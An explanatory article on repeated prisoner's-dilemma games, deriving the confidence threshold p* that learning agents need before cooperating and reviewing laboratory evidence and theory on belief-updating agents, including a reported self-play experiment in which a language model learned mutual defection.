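# Why learning agents in repeated games default to defection when unsure of their partner, and how to prevent it

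## Repeated games, learning agents and uncertainty about the partner

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can see each other's past moves. Repetition gives a player a reason to cooperate that playing once doesn't, because the partner (the other player, whatever its intentions) can respond to a move in the next round. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study cooperation among people and animals. The players can also be learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to raise their own payoff. Two such agents often settle into a pattern that leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

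In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, play a ten-round game against current and earlier copies of itself. In each round, both copies chose A or B at the same time. If both chose A, each earned 3 points. If both chose B, each earned 1. If they differed, the copy that chose B earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more frequent, and rewarded each copy only for its own score. In all three training runs, the average ended at 1.0 points a round, which means that both copies were choosing B every time, although each would have earned 3 points a round if both had chosen A.

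Nobody had told the model to exploit its partner. Models from several developers began such training with scores above 1, and their scores gradually fell in the same way. The same model reached 2.96 points a round when Piche and colleagues added one term to the training rule, so the game did not force the result.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its payoffs

The game in that experiment is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. A is "cooperate" and B is "defect"; Piche and colleagues changed the labels so that the model could not just recall what it had read about the game. In a single round, defecting always earns more than cooperating: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

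Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that taking turns to exploit each other yields less than steady cooperation. The values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meet both conditions and are the standard example from here on.

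| Own move | Partner's move | Symbol | Standard example | Normalised form | Normalised standard example | Cost and benefit form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | 3 | 1 | 1 | b − c |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | 0 | −ℓ | −0.5 | −c |
| Defect | Cooperate | T | 5 | 1 + g | 2 | b |
| Defect | Defect | P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The normalised form makes games with different payoffs comparable. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, obtain it by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P, which leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. Mutual cooperation then pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and two numbers describe the rest:

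- g = (T − R)/(R − P) is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator. In the standard example it is 2/2 = 1.
- ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P) is the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the standard example it is 1/2 = 0.5.

A player who is sure that its partner will reciprocate needs to weigh only g against the value of future cooperation, while one who is unsure must also consider ℓ.

Much of the work on evolution and learning uses a simpler version, the donation game. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023), cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit b, with b > c > 0. Dividing the payoffs by b − c gives g = ℓ = c/(b − c), so a single ratio determines the whole game. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does. This is not true of the standard example with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where g is twice ℓ, so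 a result proved for the donation game need not carry over to it.

### Strategies that look back one round

A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move after every possible history. There are enormously many strategies, but the literature mostly uses a few simple ones that depend only on the last round. The table gives each strategy's move after each possible outcome of that round. The player's own last move is written first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

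| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C with probability q, otherwise D | C | C with probability q, otherwise D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | C | D | D | C |

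Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but forgives a defection with probability q. How often it can safely forgive depends on the payoffs; the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives q = 1/3 for the standard example. Grim trigger never returns to cooperation once either player has defected, since it defects after every outcome except mutual cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0.

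All of these except always-defect and always-cooperate are conditional strategies, meaning the next move depends on what the partner has done. For strategies that depend only on the partner's last move, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, write p for the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and q for the chance of cooperating after the partner defects. The difference r = p − q, called the degree of reciprocity, measures how strongly the next move depends on the partner's last one. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 has r = 2/3, and both always-defect and always-cooperate have r = 0. A player has no reason to cooperate with a partner whose r is 0, however often that partner cooperates, because the player's current move doesn't affect the partner's next one.

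### Patience and equilibrium

Whether a conditional strategy can sustain cooperation depends on how much the future matters. The continuation probability δ is the chance that another round follows the current one. At δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. δ can also be the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is then called the discount factor, and machine-learning papers usually write it as γ. The calculations are the same either way.

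A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a particular strategy of the partner. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Two always-defect players are in equilibrium at any δ, since cooperating with a partner that defects regardless only loses points. Two grim-trigger players are also in equilibrium if δ is high enough. Cooperating throughout earns each of them 3 in every round, a total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the first round earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, these totals are 30 and 14. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is at least 1/2, and for other payoffs the threshold is g/(1 + g).

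The argument depends on an uncertain ending. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) observe in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome when the horizon is fixed and known. This probably does not explain the ten-round experiment above, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed length and on games of random length.

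A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat the player would not want to carry out. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including those in which somebody has already defected. Grim trigger meets this requirement when δ is at least 1/2, because after a defection both players defect forever and neither can gain by doing otherwise. Tit-for-tat generally fails it. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects once at δ = 0.9. If the other retaliates as its strategy requires, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of about 26 points. It would earn 30 by letting the defection pass, which would restore mutual cooperation.

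Win-stay, lose-shift can also be a subgame perfect equilibrium. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for this that amounts to δ > g. In the standard example g = 1, so no δ is high enough. A player who defects on a win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, while a player who keeps cooperating earns 3 and 3. Both total 6, but the second round is discounted, so the defector earns more.

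The folk theorem describes what patient players can achieve in repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for subgame perfect equilibrium in two-player games with discounting. If δ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium for every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile partner (1 point a round in the standard example). Mutual cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and the theorem does not determine which one they will play.

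People do not reliably select the cooperative equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled laboratory data from 15 papers in which subjects played many repeated games for money. In the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the opening round when an equilibrium could support cooperation, compared with 14 per cent when none could. Patience evidently helps, but about half of experienced players still opened with defection when cooperation was sustainable. Much of the remaining variation depends on how robust cooperation is to uncertainty about the partner. One measure of this is p*, the lowest confidence in the partner that makes cooperating worthwhile.

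### Three kinds of learner

The way agents learn determines which equilibrium they reach. Bertrand and colleagues point out that this matters because there are several equilibria, with very different amounts of cooperation. Most of the research is on three kinds of learner.

A belief-updating agent assigns probabilities to what its partner might do, revises them as it observes the partner's moves, and chooses the move with the best expected result. A gradient-following agent represents its strategy as adjustable numbers, such as p and q, and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that most increases its payoff. The language models in the opening example learned this way, with millions of adjustable numbers. A value-learning agent estimates the long-run payoff of each move in each situation, corrects the estimate after each round, and usually makes the move with the highest estimate.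 The best-known version is Q-learning, which Bertrand and colleagues study.

In their simplest form, all three are independent learners, meaning that each improves its own payoff and treats the partner as part of a fixed environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this simplification is exact when the partner's strategy is fixed but wrong when both agents are learning at once.

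### What it can mean to be unsure of the partner

An agent faces strategic uncertainty when it does not know its partner's strategy, even if it fully knows the rules and payoffs. This uncertainty can have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The partner may follow a fixed strategy that the agent has not identified. Observation can reveal it, though sometimes the agent must risk future cooperation to find out. Suppose that an agent and its partner have cooperated in every round. That record fits every strategy in the table except always-defect. The agent would have to defect to tell the remaining strategies apart, and if the partner turns out to play grim trigger, that defection ends cooperation for good. Another approach is to supply the missing information from outside. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*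 (2026) describes an experiment whose prompts specified one cooperative pattern of play to the agents, so that they had less to guess.

The partner may instead behave partly at random. In the extreme case, it tosses a coin each round. Cooperating then earns the agent 1.5 points a round on average, and defecting earns 3. Because the partner ignores what the agent does, cooperating brings no later reward to make up the difference. Always-defect is therefore the best response, and further observation will only confirm this. Bertrand and colleagues show the same for value-learning. When both copies of an agent choose their moves uniformly at random, the value estimates can settle only on always-defect. Early in training, agents explore by making random moves, so each gives the other good reason to learn defection before either has learned a conditional strategy.

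Randomness can also come from error, when a partner means to cooperate but defects by accident. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built a belief-updating agent that distinguishes accidental from deliberate defections. If one move in ten goes wrong, and the agent was 95 per cent sure that its partner meant to cooperate, then after seeing a defection it should still put the chance of an accident at about 68 per cent. If it had been less than 90 per cent sure, a deliberate defection would be the more likely explanation. An agent that treats every defection as deliberate will retaliate far too often.

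Finally, the partner may be changing because it is learning too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that as one agent's strategy evolves, it changes which strategy is best for the others. An agent's past observations then describe a partner that has since changed, partly in response to the agent's own behaviour. In Mahadew and Shock's experiments, an agent playing against a tit-for-tat partner, whose strategy never changes, suffered no sudden collapse at any error rate up to 25 per cent. Two copies of the agent cooperated almost perfectly without errors, but their mutual cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent. Each copy's retaliation raised the other's estimate of hostile intent, and the further retaliation this provoked made those estimates correct.

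## Calculating how much confidence in the partner cooperation requires

Suppose that an agent knows the payoffs and knows that its partner plays either grim trigger or always-defect, but not which. The agent must choose between the same two strategies before the first round. If the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating brings a gain that lasts for the rest of the game. If the partner always defects, an agent that cooperates does worse in the first round, then defects too. The minimum probability of grim trigger at which the agent should cooperate depends only on the payoffs and the continuation probability δ.

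### Deriving the threshold

The table gives the agent's total payoff over the game in each case, using the normalised payoffs (1 per round for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection).

| Agent's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always-defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Let p now stand for the probability the agent assigns to grim trigger. Its expected totals are then:

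- for grim trigger, p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ
- for always-defect, p(1 + g)

Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in p gives p[1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) + ℓ] = ℓ. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ))

Grim trigger earns more than always-defect when p is above p*. The beliefs from 0 to p*, where always-defect earns more, make up the basin of always-defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette use the size of this basin to measure how vulnerable cooperation is to strategic uncertainty, and set the size to 1 when no equilibrium supports cooperation.

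The arithmetic is easier to follow in the original points of the standard example. At δ = 0.9, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, so cooperation gains 16. Against always-defect, an agent that opens with cooperation earns 9 points and one that defects throughout earns 10, so the loss is 1. The agent therefore needs a confidence p* of 1/(1 + 16), or about 0.06, that its partner plays grim trigger. At δ = 0.75 the gain falls to 4 points and p* is 1/5. At δ = 0.6 the gain is 1 point, the same as the loss, and p* is 1/2.

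Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that tit-for-tat can replace grim trigger in this calculation. Both strategies always cooperate with a cooperator and defect from the second round against always-defect, so the four totals stay the same. With a tit-for-tat partner, though, the agent has another option, alternating between defecting and cooperating. In the standard example, this earns more than steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for instance, alternating earns 7.8 points and cooperating 7.5.

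### The equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds

At δ = g/(1 + g), p* equals 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only for an agent that is certain of its partner. This value of δ is the equilibrium threshold from the previous section, which is 0.5 in the standard example.

A stricter test is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988 to choose between equilibria. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more against a partner that is equally likely to play either. Grim trigger passes this test when p* is below 1/2, which happens when δ exceeds

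(g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the standard example, that threshold is 0.6. For δ between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but an agent should attempt it only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to reciprocate.

The loss ℓ affects the risk-dominance threshold but not the equilibrium threshold. With δ = 0.75 and g = 1, raising ℓ from 0.5, its value in the standard example, to 8 raises the required confidence p* from 0.2 to 0.8, while the equilibrium threshold stays at 0.5. An experiment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey used the same δ and g with ℓ = 8, and very few subjects cooperated.

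In the donation game, g and ℓ both equal c/(b − c), so the formula reduces to p* = [(1 − δ)/δ] × c/(b − c).

### What the fallback contributes

The required confidence is low at δ = 0.9 because the agent stops cooperating after one bad round. An agent that cooperates unconditionally earns 0 points in every round against always-defect, where defecting would have earned 10 in total. Against grim trigger, it still gains 16 points over defecting. It therefore needs a confidence of 10/26, or about 38 per cent, that its partner is playing grim trigger, compared with 6 per cent for an agent that retaliates.

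| δ | Confidence needed with grim trigger or tit-for-tat | Confidence needed with always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.34 |

Longer games widen the difference between the two thresholds. As δ approaches 1, the threshold for a conditional strategy falls to zero, because a single bad round hardly matters in a very long game. For always-cooperate, the loss grows with the length of the game just as the gain does, so the threshold never falls below ℓ/(1 + ℓ), which is 1/3 here. A designer can therefore make cooperation worthwhile with much less trustworthy partners by letting the agent stop cooperating after its partner defects.

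### When some partners can be exploited

So far the partner has been either a reciprocator or a defector. Adding a third possibility, a partner that cooperates whatever happens, can make defection the better choice even in long games. Suppose that the agent thinks always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat equally likely. At δ = 0.9 the normalised totals are:

| Agent's strategy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
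|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 20 | 0 | 2 | 7.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | −0.5 | 10 | 6.5 |

Always-defect gives up 8 against tit-for-tat but gains 10 against always-cooperate, which never retaliates. Raising δ does not help cooperation when g = 1 and the two partners are equally likely. In each later round, defecting on the always-cooperate partner gains g, while cooperating with the tit-for-tat partner gains 1, so the two gains cancel. Always-defect therefore keeps its first-round advantage of 0.83 at every δ.

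For a very patient agent, tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect only if the probability of a reciprocating partner is more than g times the probability of an unconditional cooperator. In the standard example, the agent must believe that reciprocators are more common than unconditional cooperators. Confidence that the partner will cooperate is not enough, because an agent could be two-thirds sure that its partner will cooperate on the first move, as in this example, and still do better by defecting.

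The agent could also find out which partner it has by defecting in the first round. A partner that defects in that round must be always-defect, and the agent keeps defecting. If the partner cooperates, the agent cooperates in the second round. An always-cooperate partner cooperates again in that round, and the agent defects from the third round onwards. A tit-for-tat partner retaliates in the second round, then returns to cooperation because the agent has just cooperated, and the agent cooperates from the third round onwards. At δ = 0.9 this probing strategy averages 9.58, more than either strategy in the table. It earns 19.1 against the unconditional cooperator, nearly as much as always-defect does, and 9.65 against the reciprocator, nearly as much as tit-for-tat does.

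That result depends on the reciprocator forgiving the probe. If the reciprocator plays grim trigger instead, the agent earns about 1.1 from it, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout. The average drops to 6.75, which is less than the agent would earn by always defecting. Probing also fails when both players do it, because each defects in the first round, concludes that the other always defects, and never cooperates again.

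### Whether people follow the threshold

Laboratory experiments can test whether p* predicts what people do. In a typical session, each game ends at random and subjects then change partners, so they are unsure which strategies are common among the other participants. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects, covering 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ. The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round.

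| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equilibrium supports cooperation | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| An equilibrium supports cooperation | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

People cooperate fairly often in their first game, whatever the payoffs. With experience, they mostly stop cooperating if cooperation is not risk-dominant, and cooperate slightly more if it is. Many sessions ended before the fifteenth game, so the figures for that game come from fewer than half of the subjects, and small changes between the seventh and fifteenth games may reflect who was still playing.

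The equilibrium and risk-dominance rows overlap because risk-dominant cooperation is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, separate the cases using 161 sessions, including most of the same data. Over all rounds, subjects cooperated 10.5 per cent of the time when no equilibrium supported cooperation, 18.6 per cent when one did but cooperation was not risk-dominant, and 53.6 per cent when it was risk-dominant. A cooperative equilibrium therefore makes little difference unless cooperation is also reasonably safe.

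Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment shows the effect in more detail. They assigned 266 students to one of six combinations of δ and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fixed the other payoffs at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The last column gives the estimated percentage of subjects playing always-defect late in the session, from the 2016 survey. The values of p* come from the formula.

| δ | R | p* | Playing always-defect (%) |
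|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 49 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 0 |

Always-defect becomes rare only when p* is well below 1/2. At p* = 0.38, where cooperation is risk-dominant, about half of the subjects still played always-defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette also saw cooperation decline as subjects gained experience in several sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant.

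These experiments also suggest that exploitable partners matter less among people than in the three-strategy example. The survey estimated that at most 8 per cent of subjects used always-cooperate in 16 of 17 treatments, and 24 per cent in the other. Always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most subjects in 15 of the 17. Assuming that every partner is either a defector or a reciprocator is therefore a fair approximation for people. It may be a poor one for untrained agents, many of which might ignore what their partners do.

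### Removing the uncertainty

If uncertainty about their partner stops people from cooperating, they should cooperate much more reliably when they know their partner's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a robot and told them that it followed grim trigger. The screen also showed the robot's upcoming move before each choice. With g = 1, cooperating earned more than defecting when δ was above 0.5 and less when it was below.

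Among 100 university students, opening cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the survey's estimates that it would rise only from 16 to 63 per cent for two human players with 25 games of experience. People respond more strongly to δ when they know what the partner will do, although this comparison relies on estimates from other experiments rather than a control group playing the same games.

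But people did not play optimally even when they knew their partner's strategy. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the students cooperated in the first round, although defecting would have earned them more. At δ = 0.7, about a quarter defected, giving up an expected 250 points for 190. Over half cooperated at least once after defecting, which can never increase a player's points against grim trigger. Only two of the 100 made the best choice every time. Some of the defection between human partners is therefore probably error, which no measure of strategic uncertainty can explain.

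The type of partner also affects how well the theory predicts cooperation. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human partners with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold predicted people's cooperation better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithm.

### More than two players

When cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates, an agent must consider the chance that all of its partners will reciprocate. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) extends p* to this case. If the agent believes that each of its N − 1 partners will independently reciprocate with probability p, the chance that they all do is pᴺ⁻¹. The required confidence in each partner is therefore the (N − 1)th root of the two-player p*. With the standard payoffs at δ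 = 0.9, an agent needs 6 per cent confidence in a single partner, 39 per cent in each of three, or 73 per cent in each of nine. If all the partners are sure to act alike, 6 per cent is enough for any number of them.

To see which assumption describes people better, the researchers varied the group size and the amount a player gained by defecting, with δ fixed at 0.75. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the paper, report these cooperation rates for the last five of 20 games:

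| Players | Gain from defecting | p* if partners are independent | p* if partners act alike | Opening round (%) | Later rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3 | 45.0 |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 35.7 | 18.4 |

Adding players sharply reduced cooperation, so people did not behave as if their partners would all act alike. Calculating p* as if partners choose independently predicts cooperation fairly well in later rounds, with 45 and 41 per cent cooperation in the two groups where p* is 0.33 and much less where it is 0.69. It predicts the opening round less well. Players in four-player games with little to gain from defecting opened with cooperation far more often than players in two-player games with the same p*, but many of these attempts to cooperate then failed.

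Boczoń and colleagues also let groups of four exchange messages before playing a game in which cooperation had almost disappeared. Cooperation rose to 95 per cent in the opening round and 80 per cent later. The messages made players more confident in each other but left the payoffs and δ, and therefore p*, unchanged.

### How experience pushes groups apart

People seem to base their beliefs about their partners largely on the partners they have already met. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, subjects whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game the same way, usually with a different partner. Subjects were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a 15-round game than after a five-round one.

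Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a simple model of this dependence on experience that predicts, before a session begins, how much players will cooperate. A simulated player's probability of cooperating in its first game depends on how far δ is above or below the risk-dominance threshold. After each game, the player becomes more likely to repeat its opening move, by an amount that grows with the payoff it received. Within a game, players nearly always repeat their moves after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and each cooperates about a third of the time after a round where their moves differed.

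A game with g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8 lies exactly on the risk-dominance threshold. Under the model, a new player in this game has a 43 per cent chance of opening with cooperation. If both players then cooperate for five rounds, that chance rises to 66 per cent in the next game. If the player instead exploits its partner once and both defect for the remaining four rounds, the chance falls to 31 per cent. Players who start with the same tendencies can therefore come to behave differently because of whom they met.

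Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model on sessions it had not been fitted to, and its typical error in predicting average cooperation was about 12 percentage points. The error was about 14 points for a regression using only the distance from the risk-dominance threshold, and about 23 for a constant prediction. The model's advantage over the regression was larger for kinds of game absent from the fitting data. In the model's estimates, learning accounts for about 88 per cent of the variation between treatments in people's first moves in the last game of a session. The payoffs and δ therefore influence behaviour mainly by determining which opening moves are rewarded.

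In the data, opening cooperation declines over a session when δ is below the risk-dominance threshold and grows when δ exceeds it by more than 0.15. In the standard example, it grows when δ is above 0.75, where p* is below 0.2. When δ is between these two levels, cooperation stays at around half on average, but it can rise or fall in individual groups. Even after 10,000 simulated games with payoffs in this intermediate range, the model's 90 per cent interval for a group's cooperation rate ran from 0 to 79 per cent. A few test runs in that range could therefore be misleading about what a population will do.

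### What p* leaves unexplained

Researchers do not yet know whether p* is the best way to combine δ, g and ℓ. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold predicts human cooperation about as well. The two measures have a correlation of −0.92 across the treatments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, so those data cannot separate their effects. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried both and got slightly better predictions from the distance. For an agent's designer, p* has the advantage of being a probability, which the designer can compare directly with the agent's estimate of its partner.

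The calculation also assumes that the agent commits to a strategy at the start, that neither player makes mistakes, and that the agent holds a definite belief about its partner. An agent that updates its beliefs during play can switch strategies after a few rounds, and a Q-learning agent has no explicit belief to compare with p*.

The threshold p* is the confidence that cooperation requires, but the payoffs do not determine how confident an agent will be. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, an agent should cooperate if it puts the chance of a reciprocating partner at 10 per cent, and defect if it puts the chance at 5 per cent. Two agents with the 5 per cent estimate would defect in every round, so neither would ever see evidence that its estimate was too low.

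## Predicting what belief-updating agents will do

Belief-updating agents use Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities they give to their partner's possible strategies. After every round, they multiply each probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced the partner's latest move, then rescale the results to add up to 1. When two such agents play each other, a small difference in their starting probabilities can determine whether they cooperate for the whole game or not at all.

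Suppose each agent considers only grim trigger and always-defect, with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. The threshold p* is then about 5.9 per cent. The table compares two agents that start just below the threshold with two that start just above it.

| Initial probability of grim trigger | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting | First move of both | Probability of grim trigger after round 1 | Total each earns |
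|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.05 | 10.20 | Defect | 0% | 10 |
| 7% | 10.47 | 10.28 | Cooperate | 100% | 30 |

Grim trigger never defects in the first round. So when the agents that start at 5 per cent see each other defect, Bayes' rule sets the probability of grim trigger to zero, and no later observation can raise it. The agents that start at 7 per cent see each other cooperate, which rules out always-defect in the same way. In both pairs, each agent predicts the other correctly in every round after the first, but the cooperating pair earns three times as much.

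Cooperation requires both agents to start above the threshold. If one starts below it at 5 per cent and the other above it at 7, the more confident agent cooperates, sees a defection and stops cooperating. The less confident agent learns that its partner was willing to reciprocate, but it also knows that grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so it keeps defecting.

### Why a forgiving partner can make matters worse

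For agents that update their beliefs, replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat in their hypotheses makes cooperation much harder. Such an agent can probe its partner, as in the previous section, by defecting once and cooperating afterwards if the partner cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 29.3 points, only 0.7 less than cooperating throughout. Against always-defect, it earns 10 points, 1 more than opening with cooperation. Cooperating first is therefore better only if the agent puts the chance of tit-for-tat above 1/1.7, or about 59 per cent.

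Two agents that both start at 50 per cent will therefore test each other with an opening defection and never cooperate. The 6 per cent threshold applies only to an agent that commits to its strategy in advance, so a designer who wants that lower threshold must prevent the agent from running this test.

### When beliefs become accurate

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved the main general result about such agents in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. In their model, the players of an infinitely repeated game know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about each other's strategies, update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually follow, the players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play comes as close as desired to that of a Nash equilibrium.

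Compatibility holds if each player gives the others' true strategies a positive prior probability, however small. This condition is called a grain of truth. Suppose the partner's true strategy involves no randomness and the agent gives it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Each time the agent gives a probability of one half or less to the move the partner then makes, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true strategy. Ten doublings would take that probability above 1, so the agent can predict this badly at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

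Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a hypothesis can describe how the partner learns as well as how it currently plays. A belief-updating agent can therefore anticipate changes in its partner's behaviour, which an independent learner cannot do.

But agents can predict each other accurately and still defect. Both pairs in the table satisfy the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Agents that start at 5 per cent defect in every round, and each gave that strategy a probability of 95 per cent. Agents that start at 7 per cent behave exactly like grim trigger, to which each gave a probability of 7 per cent. Both pairs are in equilibrium from the first round, and the prior determines which equilibrium they play.

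### Why a grain of truth is hard to supply

Each agent's best response to its beliefs is a strategy that its partner must include among its own hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets this requirement. Each hypothesis is a strategy that cooperates until a fixed round or until the partner defects, and defects from then on. At the extremes, the fixed round never comes (grim trigger) or is the first round (always-defect). The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also a strategy of this kind. Two agents that best-respond in this way either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

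Adding tit-for-tat breaks this property because the best response may no longer be on the list. For example, the opening test above, "defect once, then cooperate if the partner cooperated", is neither tit-for-tat nor always-defect. Suppose one agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to tit-for-tat and the other 70 per cent, with the rest on always-defect. In round 1, the first agent defects as a test and the second cooperates. In round 2, the first agent cooperates because it is now sure that it faces tit-for-tat. The second agent has then seen a defection followed by cooperation, which neither of its hypotheses allows, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

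Adding the missing strategy to the list may not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this changes the other agent's beliefs and so its best response, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. A satisfactory list must already contain the best responses of agents that use it. Leike and colleagues cite impossibility results by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, showing that no list with a grain of truth can have certain desirable properties all at once.

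Leike and colleagues found a list of strategies that contains its own best responses and includes every strategy a computer program can follow. They used a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability. The program may query the same oracle, which could create a contradiction if it queried which of two outputs it was more likely to produce and then produced the other. The oracle avoids this by answering such a query at random, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

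With this oracle, agents that predict each other can all have a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to them in any infinitely repeated game whose rules they know. The oracle is not computable. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but there is no way to tell when the approximation is good enough. The result therefore shows that mutual prediction is consistent in principle, but a designer still has to use a shorter list of strategies, which may omit the partner's true one.

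### When the agent must also learn the game

In a repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves, an agent's mistaken beliefs about moves it never makes matter little to the theorem, since the resulting play still matches some Nash equilibrium. If the agent must also learn the payoffs, play may not match any equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. One agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but each starts out almost certain that any change will bring zero reward forever, so neither tries one and discovers its error.

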